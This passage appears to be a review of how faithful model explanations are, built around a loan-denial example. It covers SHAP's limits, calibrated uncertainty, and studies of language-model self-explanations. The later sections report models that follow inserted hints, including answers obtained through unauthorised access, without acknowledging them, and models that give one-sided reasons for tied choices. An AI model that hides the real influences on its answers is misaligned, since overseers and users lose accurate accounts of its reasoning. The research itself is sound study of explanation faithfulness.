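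So far, the contributions have added up. When features interact, the number beside a dropped reason no longer measures how much information the reader loses.

The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs, A and B, are fair coin tosses, so the average output is 0.5. When A is 1 and B is 0, the output is 1, and SHAP divides the 0.5 increase over the average between A and B. If A is added first, the expected output stays at 0.5 because B could still be 0 or 1. Adding B then raises it to 1, so B receives the full 0.5. If B is added first, A receives the full 0.5. Averaged over both orders, each input receives 0.25.

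Knowing A alone leaves the prediction at 0.5, but a reader who sees only "A: +0.25" would add it to the average and expect 0.75. Dropping one of the two equal reasons therefore loses the whole explanation rather than half of it. On its own, A does no better than an empty list on sufficiency, but it does as well as the full pair on comprehensiveness, because replacing A with a random value lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, just as replacing both inputs does.

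In a credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. A missed payment raises the log-odds by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5, each independently. A version of SHAP splits the 4 equally between credit history and card use, so a list of two reasons names the missed payment and the recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the card-use figure was a mistake in the applicant's file, the list would give the applicant no reason to check it.

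Testing one feature at a time can fail in the opposite way, by missing features that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test shows no effect for either. The lender should therefore change the most important features in pairs as well as singly, which is manageable because twelve features make only 66 pairs. If two features act mainly together, the letter should give them as one reason, such as "a short credit history combined with high card use".

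### What the impossibility theorem proves

Readers often treat an attribution as advice. If income contributes heavily to a denial, they assume that a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

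The problem arises even in a model whose only feature is income. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.52 for the applicant and an average of 0.35 over past borrowers. Completeness fixes income's attribution at the difference, +0.17, regardless of how the prediction changes just above or below the applicant's income. Two such models can therefore give the same attribution even if earning a little more lowers the predicted risk in one and raises it in the other, as long as their predictions at other incomes keep the average at 0.35.

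Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a test between two possible behaviours, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of a correct answer if the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, since it gives 0.5 for both. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values away from the applicant's own and that the family of models includes certain simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to include these functions, but linear models aren't, and attributions give the right answer for linear models.

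This theorem applies to a single fixed model with exact attributions, unlike the theorem about collinear features. It doesn't imply an error in SHAP's calculations, since +0.17 correctly compares the applicant with the average borrower. The guarantee also has to hold for every model in the family, so the theorem alone doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about real models.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on neural networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the change in output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the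 case. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

Their remedy is to decide on the exact question and put it to the model directly. If the lender wants to know whether slightly lower card balances would have changed the decision, it can lower them in the application and run the model again. For the question of whether a feature matters at all nearby, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are necessary. A test with n runs never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

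1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest effect of interest, δ is how far the feature may move and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect a real effect 92% of the time.

The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together. For ten features at the same settings, detecting an effect with 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for a credit model but would take a lot of computation for a large language model. Direct testing also requires knowing the reader's question, which a general-purpose list of reasons does not.

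### Whether larger models need lossier explanations

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that the loss from shortening must grow as models do. An explanation can only be so long before it overwhelms people, and anything short of a full record of the model's parameters and internal signals leaves something out. If models keep growing while explanations stay the same size, explanations must leave out more and move further from what the model actually did. Better diagrams can help people take in somewhat more, but there is still a limit.

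The ceiling is real, but the letter is far below it when measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. Picking four of twelve features takes about 9 bits, and naming one reason in the applicant's favour from the remaining eight takes only 3 more. With the contributions attached, that one reason moves the reader's estimate from 0.67 to 0.50. Limited space therefore doesn't justify leaving out savings.

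A more serious objection is that Sarkar measures compression against the whole model, while the reader asks about one decision. A balanced decision tree with about 1,000 leaves puts each applicant through ten tests, and one with a million leaves uses twenty. The second tree is a thousand times larger, but a complete account of one decision is only twice as long. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, ten pixels out of 784 were enough to fix the decision between 3 and 5 with an average probability of 0.99.

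Sarkar partly concedes this. He accepts that knowing every parameter may be unnecessary if parameters are the wrong level of description, just as engineers can predict how a fluid will flow without following its particles. But if parameters are the wrong level, counting them doesn't measure how much an explanation loses.

Some decisions need almost all the inputs, even in very small models. For example, the exclusive-or extended to ten coin tosses outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. When the output is 1, SHAP gives each input 0.05. Knowing any nine inputs still leaves the prediction at 0.5, so no shortened list gives any information about the outcome.

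Explanations of close decisions are also usually hard to shorten, even when the same model's other decisions can be explained briefly. For the remaining reasons to guarantee the applicant's denial, the lender could leave out only features that together could never lower the log-odds by more than 0.08. For an applicant at 0.95, the limit is 2.94, so a few reasons may be enough.

Another reply is that the lender may not need a large model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. She uses "sparse" for models that fit on a sheet of paper, such as scorecards, small optimised decision trees, and additive models with a separate curve for each feature.

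Rudin explains this through the Rashomon set. Noise makes complex models generalise worse, so developers have to choose from simpler families, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. When the set of good models is large, it probably contains some simple ones, because simple functions can closely approximate many complicated ones. For example, when her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because power engineers could understand the simpler model, they spotted problems in the data, and fixing these made the predictions more accurate.

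Rudin has spent years developing interpretable models, and in this paper she states her position rather than reporting a new comparison. She also limits her claim, acknowledging that very large neural networks dominate image problems, where labels have little noise because an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. She says the same of language. Her reply is strong for lending, where similar borrowers often have different outcomes, but it does little to help someone who has to explain a language model's answer.

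The replies show that explanations need not get worse as models grow. But a large network may still use its inputs in ways that no short list captures, and Macdonald and colleagues' result means that nobody has a fast, general way to check. If the lender used a sparse model, its letter could list every contribution. The model could still give the applicant a score of 0.52, but the reader could see that the case was close.

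### When leaving reasons out misleads

A good explanation can be incomplete. Sarkar summarises Tim Miller's review of research on human explanation in philosophy, social science and cognitive science. Miller found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened, and that they select a few causes from what may be an infinite number. Someone who arrives late can explain why by saying their bus was cancelled, without describing the rest of the bus network. The applicant is also asking about a contrast: why the lender denied the loan rather than approving it.

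Which reasons to keep depends on what the reader will do with them. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a fairly short list on which acting on any item would change the outcome. The scientist can rule out false leads and would rather read a long list than miss a discovery.

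A selection of reasons misleads when the omitted ones would have changed what the reader concludes or does. For the applicant at 0.52, correcting any one of the four listed problems would have led to approval. Even the smallest, debt, contributes 0.25, three times the margin. For the applicant at 0.79, correcting any one problem would not change the decision, and correcting all four would only bring the score to the threshold. Both applicants get the same letter, but the first has a good reason to fix one problem and reapply soon, while the second could spend a year fixing one problem and be denied again.

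The lender also has a stake in which reasons the letter gives. Sarkar argues that people always give explanations with some outcome in mind, and a letter that makes every denial look settled will probably attract fewer complaints. Subhash and colleagues recommend checking whether explanations are equally faithful for different groups of people. The lender can do this by comparing the implied margin with the actual one across all its denials. The gap might be larger for older applicants, for instance, if their savings often count in their favour but never appear in the letter. The same template would then mislead them more than it misleads others.

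The lender could say all this in a short letter: "Your application fell just short. High card balances, a late payment, a short credit history and high debt counted most against you. Your savings and steady income counted in your favour and nearly made up for them. Correcting any one of the four problems would have been enough for approval." Before sending the last sentence, the lender should change each feature in turn and rerun the model to check that it is true. For the applicant at 0.79, the lender should leave that sentence out.

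## Testing the reasons a language model gives for its answer

With a credit model, the lender can compute all twelve contributions and check its letter against them. When a language model reads the application and answers "deny", the lender has only the reasons the model writes, so it has to test them by changing the application and seeing how the answer and the explanation change.

### An explanation is newly written text

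A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To explain a denial, the model reads the application followed by the word "deny" and continues with text that fits both. It has no record of its earlier computation.

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but it isn't a record of the computation that produced the answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The words on the board allow the person to continue, but they may leave out most of the mental work and may be in a private code.

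One numerical example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. The list contains everything the program needs for the next step, but it doesn't show the formula. Another program could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still arrive at 42, but a reader who took the written numbers for the real values would get every one wrong.

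The example shows that reasoning text can help a model without explaining its computation, but it does not show that language models use such codes. When a model explains its answer, it processes the same application with the same parameters. The explanation may therefore reflect some of the tendencies that produced the answer, though only experiments can show how much.

### Opposite answers with one-sided reasons

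Suppose the language model gives "deny" a probability of 0.52 and the program picks the answer at random according to the probabilities. In 100 runs, the lender would get about 52 denials and 48 approvals. The model might explain a denial by writing that the card balances and the late payment outweigh the savings, and an approval by writing that the savings and steady income outweigh the card balances. Both explanations may list factors that influence the model's output, but neither mentions that a random draw determined the answer.

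Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that answers and explanations can both vary between identical runs, so a single run is weak evidence about either. The lender could set the program to pick the most probable token every time. This makes the answer more repeatable but hides the model's uncertainty, because a model that is almost evenly split would then deny the loan in all 100 runs.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives a real example of a tie with a one-sided explanation. In a driving dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle would have required going straight in both cases, so it can't have broken the tie.

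### The intervention test

Researchers can test for such failures by adding something to the input. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a version that would work as follows for the lender:

1. Run the model on the original application and record the answer.
2. Insert one factor, such as "The branch manager considers this applicant a bad risk", and run the model again.
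3. Record whether the answer changed.
4. Ask the model to explain its new answer, and record whether the explanation mentions the inserted factor.
5. Repeat this with many applications, and correlate the two records.

A faithful explanation should mention the factor if it changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise. In an invented test with 100 insertions, the results might be:

| | Explanation mentions the factor | Explanation doesn't mention it | Total |
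|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Answer stays the same | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The correlation is

(24 × 56 − 6 × 14) / √(30 × 70 × 38 × 62) = 1,260 / 2,224 ≈ 0.57,

where 1 means that mentions match changes perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Many earlier tests used only the top row, which gives a score of 80%. A model that mentioned 80% of all insertions, whether or not they changed the answer, would also score 80%, but its correlation would be 0.

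The correlation also depends on how often the insertions change the answer. If explanations mention 80% of the factors that change the answer and 20% of those that don't, the correlation is 0.60 when half the insertions change the answer but only 0.31 when 5% do. A lender comparing two models should therefore test them on sets in which the same share of insertions change the answer. Cheah and colleagues use sets in which half do.

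Randomness makes the test harder to interpret when the decision is close. If the probability of denial is 0.52, two runs on the same application give different answers about half the time, even when nothing has been inserted. The lender has to compare the share of denials over many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 52% to 42%, it needs about 390 runs of each version. It should also insert irrelevant text as a control, because Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that even changes in spacing or punctuation can alter a language model's answer.

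A factor can also have a large influence without changing the answer. Without savings, the applicant's log-odds of denial in the credit model would be 0.78 instead of 0.08, so the model would deny the loan either way. The test would count savings as having no influence and treat any mention of them as an error. Cheah and colleagues note that earlier work by Siegel and colleagues used a graded measure of influence. For the lender, that measure could be the change in the probability of denial, which is 17 percentage points for savings.

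### What the final answer leaves out

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The study, from March, used 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with a different hint towards the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints were:

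- a Stanford professor's opinion
- the model's supposed earlier answer
- a change in the order of the options
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- the answer an automatic grader expected
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

In 10,276 runs, one of the five text hints moved the model to the suggested answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. Models acknowledged hints involving unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but hints involving a supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

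A second method, which searched for keywords and then had three other models judge the unclear cases, gave 82.6%. The two methods differed most on the professor's opinion, where the first gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. One reason is that the keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while the judge in the first method counted only reasoning that depended on it. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues independently for the same option could therefore be counted by the keyword search but not by the judge.

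The wording of the hints may matter too. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model.

Young also searched for keywords separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer that a user reads:

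| Model | Hint mentioned in chain of thought | Hint mentioned in final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Average of all 12 models | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would not have learned about any of the hints. Young calls this suppression, but that word may be too strong. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to include reasons. The percentages are also approximate because they are based on keyword counts. The gap still shows how much information a reader can miss by seeing only a short answer instead of the long chain of thought behind it.

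The lender could lose information in the same way. In its chain of thought, the model might weigh the applicant's savings against the card balances and conclude that the case is close, but then give the final answer "Deny: high card balances and a late payment." If the lender keeps the chain of thought, it can compare the factors in both texts and see which ones the final answer leaves out. It shouldn't assume that the chain of thought is complete, since in about 30% of the chains of thought, by the judge's count, the model didn't acknowledge the hint that had changed its answer.

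### Explanations that help predict the model

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from testing whether they help someone predict what the model will do next, a property researchers call simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For 7,000 pairs of similar cases, five other models predicted a model's answer to one case from its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it. In most datasets, the paired cases were real records that differed in at most two features.

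The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being explained. Because accurate predictions leave little room for improvement, the researchers also calculate

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, because the explanations corrected a third of the errors. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

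The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. In all five families tested, a model's own explanations gave a higher normalised gain, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. If so, that knowledge accounts for only a small part of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so the replacements provided 88% of the benefit. In the other families, they provided 91% to 95%.

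Some explanations made predictions worse. About 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The average normalised gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

Randomness explains some of the remaining errors, since a model that changes its answer between runs can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate the highest normalised gain possible for each. Qwen3-32B reached 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and gemma-3-27B-it reached 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. Most of the shortfall therefore had other causes.

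### How both results can hold

Suppose the branch manager's comment tips the model towards denial, and the explanation lists only card balances and a late payment. The explanation fails the intervention test because it leaves out the comment. It could still help someone predict that the model would approve a similar applicant with low balances and no late payment. An explanation can therefore contain information about how a model treats ordinary features while leaving out what decided a particular case.

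The two studies also used different kinds of influence. Young's hints included stolen answers and deference to a professor, which models may have learned not to rely on openly. The prediction study used features such as age and chest pain, which a model has no obvious reason to hide. The researchers call this a benign setting and leave open whether their results would hold for a model with an incentive to hide its reasons.

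Average accuracy can also improve despite many individual failures. The prediction results could give a lender reason to study a model's explanations in bulk, but neither study justifies treating the reasons in one applicant's letter as complete.

The prediction test can also show whether readers can tell from an explanation that a decision was close. If a letter lists four reasons for denial and nothing else, a reader will probably expect the lender to deny a similar applicant with only three of these problems. For the applicant at 0.52, that prediction would be wrong. A lender would find these errors if it tested its explanations on pairs of applicants near the threshold, but could miss them if it tested mostly clear cases.

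### The attribute a model names as most important

Researchers can also estimate a model's priorities from its past choices and compare them with its stated reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. Each model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

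Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices of each model:

log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄,

where each d is A's advantage on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each b is the weight the model appears to give that attribute. If A is two levels safer and safety has a weight of 0.6, safety contributes 1.2 in favour of A. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the estimated main reason.

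Across eight versions of four models, the regression correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the estimated main reason only 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

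Many of the mismatches occurred when the two strongest reasons for the chosen option contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between these two contributions. In the quarter with the smallest gaps, the stated and estimated reasons differed 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. The gap measures how close the two reasons were, so this result doesn't show that mismatches are more common when the choice itself is close.

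The regression only approximates the model, so a mismatch could come from an error in the regression. To check this, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the estimated main reason changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. The estimated reason therefore influenced the choice more often, though the stated reason also mattered in many cases.

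They also asked the models to score every attribute separately in a new conversation. These scores varied less across repeated runs and prompt orderings than the directly stated reasons did, but they matched the estimated main reason about as often (61.3%).

### Uncertain answers and unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought may also become less faithful when the answer is uncertain. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much of a model's answer depends on parts of the reasoning that don't logically support it. They first have a capable language model identify the steps that do. They then measure how much the answer's probabilities depend on those steps (D₂), and how much they depend on the rest of the chain of thought once those steps are known (D₁). The answer's unfaithfulness is

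D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

If the supporting steps account for 0.9 bits and the rest for 0.1, unfaithfulness is 10%. For one of the Qwen3 models, average unfaithfulness was between 2.9% and 5.5% on three datasets of mathematics and multi-step questions. It rose to between 5.0% and 7.7% when the researchers gave the model an answer and told it to keep this secret, which suggests the measure can detect hidden influences.

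In all five models and all three datasets, answers with higher entropy tended to be more unfaithful, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. When a model is almost certain of its answer, other text can do little to change the probabilities, so D₁ tends to be small. Dividing by the total only partly corrects for this, so the correlations don't show that uncertainty causes unfaithfulness.

The unfaithfulness of the whole chain of thought wasn't clearly related to the entropy of the answer, and neither measure consistently distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. A lender could check the final step more carefully when entropy is high, but low entropy doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful or the answer correct.

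### Training models to mention what changed their answers

Cheah and colleagues turned the intervention test into a training method using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted factor that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. If only 30 of 100 inserted factors changed the answer, as in the invented table, a model could average 0.70 by never mentioning any. They prevented this by making sure that half the inserted factors changed the answer.

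The researchers trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on two kinds of insertion: random words and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." With random words, the correlation between mentions of the insertion and changes in the answer reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With opinions, the reported correlations are 0.664 and 0.607, but the paper gives the same two figures for a different experiment, in which the models only had to state whether an insertion had changed their answer. One pair may be a reporting error, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

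The models that learned only to detect changes still failed to mention them in their explanations, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills. Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other. The highest correlation was 0.178, when Llama was trained on random words and tested on opinions. A model trained to disclose one kind of influence may therefore still fail to disclose others.

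Some of the improvement may not come from better explanations. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answer, and they didn't update these records as the model changed. They acknowledge that the model's answers may have drifted towards the old records. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which reduces false mentions but may remove context that a reader needs.

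In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) hid each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of a model's answer, and trained the model on examples that gave that word as the explanation. An explanation passed their test if removing the word changed the answer. When judging the sentiment of tweets, Tulu-2 13B, the larger of the two older models they trained, improved its pass rate from 14.0% to 25.5%. The models also learned two other kinds of explanation, blacking out the word and replacing it with one that would reverse the answer. Training improved 15 of the 18 results across three tasks, two models and three kinds of explanation.

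Even the words that Doi and colleagues selected for training passed only 30% to 34% of the time on this task, because often no single word could change the answer. The low pass rates therefore don't mean that most of the explanations were wrong. The test is easier to pass when a decision is close and one word can change it.

Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to rely more on the steps that support its reasoning. On one mathematics dataset, ordinary training on correct answers raised unfaithfulness across the whole chain of thought from 17.3% to 19.8%. With the best version of their method, it was 18.3%, so the method offset only part of the increase.

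None of these methods trains a model to report that a decision was close. The reward that Cheah and colleagues use could even have the opposite effect in the loan example. Since the applicant's savings don't change the denial, a model would get a higher reward for leaving them out, and its explanation would have the same flaw as the original letter. To train a model to report close decisions, a lender would have to reward it for mentioning factors that greatly change the probability of denial, including those in the applicant's favour.

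## Reporting calibrated uncertainty beside an explanation

A lender can calculate how uncertain a credit model's decision was and print that beside the reasons, without training a model to report that the decision was close.

### From a score to a probability interval

Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, introduced a form of calibration that gives two probabilities instead of one. The lender doesn't know whether the applicant will repay, so it tries both possibilities:

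1. It sets aside past borrowers with known outcomes whom the model did not train on, and scores them.
2. It adds the applicant to this group as if they had repaid, fits an isotonic regression, and reads off the applicant's probability of default, p₀.
3. It repeats this as if the applicant had defaulted, which gives p₁.
4. It reports the interval from p₀ to p₁. If it needs a single figure, it uses p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

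Suppose the applicant's score falls between two groups of past borrowers. Of the 24 just below it, 11 defaulted (46%), and of the 13 just above it, 7 defaulted (54%). Isotonic regression keeps the default rate from falling as the score rises by averaging neighbours that would break this order. If the applicant counts as having repaid, they join the group below, and the rate is 11/25, or 0.44. If they count as having defaulted, they join the group above, and the rate is 8/14, or 0.57. The interval is 0.44 to 0.57, and the single figure is 0.571/(1 − 0.440 + 0.571) = 0.505. The lender still denies the loan, but the figure is only just above the threshold, which lies within the interval.

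Vovk and Petej's original version also retrains the model with each assumed outcome. The version above keeps the model fixed, which is much cheaper.

### What the interval guarantees

Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated if the past borrowers and the applicant are independent draws from the same population. Suppose the lender waits for every loan to end, then takes p₀ for each person who repaid and p₁ for each person who defaulted. Among all the people for whom this number is 0.44, 44% will have defaulted. The lender can't use this number in advance, because choosing it requires knowing the outcome.

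A weaker result, which is easier to check, is that the expected default rate must lie between the expected values of p₀ and p₁. If p₀ averages 0.20 and p₁ averages 0.23 over thousands of applicants, but 30% of them default, something is wrong with the assumptions.

The interval can fail to contain the true probability, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it as guaranteed to do so. In one of Vovk and Petej's examples, the method ignores every feature and uses only the number of defaults, k, among n past borrowers, giving an interval from k/(n + 1) to (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 88 defaults among 200 borrowers, the interval is 43.8% to 44.3%. The theorem holds for this method, but the interval can still miss the true default rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the same borrowers runs from about 37% to 51%, so the true rate could plausibly be 47%, which is outside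 the narrower interval.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) correctly says that the interval contains a calibrated prediction. Its width shows how far one more outcome could move the estimate. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the interval narrows as the calibration set grows, so it treats the width as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A wide interval is a useful warning that the lender has little evidence about applicants with this score, but a narrow one doesn't show that the lender knows the applicant's risk precisely.

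As with conformal prediction, the guarantee fails if the applicant comes from a different population. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which predicts when drivers will change lanes, acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to its data but still uses the interval to communicate uncertainty. A lender could do the same if it presented the interval as an estimate.

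### Giving each reason an interval

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, use these intervals to explain a prediction. Their method works as follows:

1. Calibrate the applicant's score to get p₀, p₁ and p.
2. For a numerical feature such as debt, find a nearby cut-off that separates the applicant's value from others, for example 35% of income.
3. Take three typical values from the other side of the cut-off (the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles there), and put each into the application in turn. For a feature with categories, such as loan purpose, try every other category.
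4. Run the model on each altered application and calibrate the result.
5. Subtract the average of the new probabilities from p. The difference is the feature's weight.

If p′ is the average calibrated probability for the altered applications, and p₀′ and p₁′ are the averages of their lower and upper limits, the weight is p − p′, with an interval from p − p₁′ to p − p₀′. In the loan example, the results for debt might be:

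| Debt relative to income | Lower limit | Upper limit | Single figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.423 |
| 22% | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.477 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.450 |

The weight is 0.505 − 0.450 = 0.055, and its interval runs from 0.005 to 0.115. The lender could write, "Debt above 35% of income raised the estimated risk by about 5 percentage points, compared with typical lower levels of debt." This sentence is easier to interpret than a SHAP value because it states the comparison behind the number. But the weights don't add up to the difference between the applicant's probability and the average, so readers must consider each one separately.

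Löfström and colleagues give a medical example that resembles the loan case. The model puts a patient's probability of diabetes at about 0.6. Glucose above 106.5 raises it by 0.11, while the patient's age and number of pregnancies each lower it by about 0.07. Blood pressure also appears to lower it slightly, but the interval for its weight includes zero, so it may have no effect. A doctor can see from these weights that the prediction is close because the evidence conflicts.

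The method can also report the altered results directly. The lender would then see that the interval would be 0.39 to 0.50 if debt were at typical lower levels. For a numerical feature, these results don't show the smallest change that would reverse the decision, because the program tries only a few values.

With twelve numerical features and three values for each, the lender needs about 36 altered applications, far fewer than SHAP's 4,096 coalitions. Calibration is fast because the program sorts the calibration set once and can then look up each new result. The explanations have none of the sampling noise that BayesLIME's intervals measure. In tests on 25 datasets, Löfström and colleagues repeated each explanation 30 times with the same model and calibration set, and the weights were practically identical.

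### Why the guarantee doesn't cover the reasons

The theorem about Venn-Abers calibration applies to a prediction that someone can eventually compare with an outcome, such as whether the applicant repays or defaults. Nobody will observe a "true" value to compare with the 0.055 weight for debt. That weight is a difference between probabilities, and it can be inaccurate even when the probabilities are calibrated.

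Even the calibrated intervals have no strict guarantee for the altered applications. The guarantee requires these applications to come from the same population as the past borrowers, but the program creates them by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. People with card balances as high as this applicant's might rarely have debt at 15% of income.

The published formula for the weight's interval also leaves out the applicant's own interval, because it subtracts the altered results from a single figure, 0.505. Allowing both sides to vary would widen the range to between 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06 and 0.57 − 0.39 = +0.18, and the lender could no longer be sure that debt counted against the applicant at all. This range may be too cautious, since errors in the two estimates partly cancel.

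Retraining adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't measure. Löfström and colleagues retrained the model and redrew the calibration set 30 times, then measured the variance of the most important feature's weight. The variance averaged 0.015 with gradient boosting and 0.012 with random forests, close to the 0.016 for the model's own probabilities. They conclude that the method is fairly robust. But a variance of 0.015 means a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, more than the 11 points that glucose contributed in the diabetes example. A lender still has to check how the reasons it gives change between equally accurate models.

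On the PyPI page for *calibrated-explanations*, a Python package, the developers claim that calibrating separately for each group makes the explanation intervals valid within each group. The theorem supports this for predictions if the assumptions hold within the group, but not for the weights. Separate calibration can still show that the lender has too little data on a group, since that group's intervals will tend to be wider.

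### The faster version

In *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) cut the average time for an explanation from 0.220 seconds to 0.002 across 25 datasets. A few slow datasets account for much of the difference. The original method's median time was 0.045 seconds, and Löfström and colleagues put the typical speed-up at about 30 times.

The faster version alters the calibration data in advance instead of altering each new application. For debt, it makes several copies of past borrowers' records, scrambles the debt figures or adds noise to them, and builds a separate calibrator from the altered copies. For each new applicant, it then compares the ordinary calibrated probability with the one from the debt calibrator. The preparation takes about 25 times as long as for the original method, but still averages only about a thousandth of a second.

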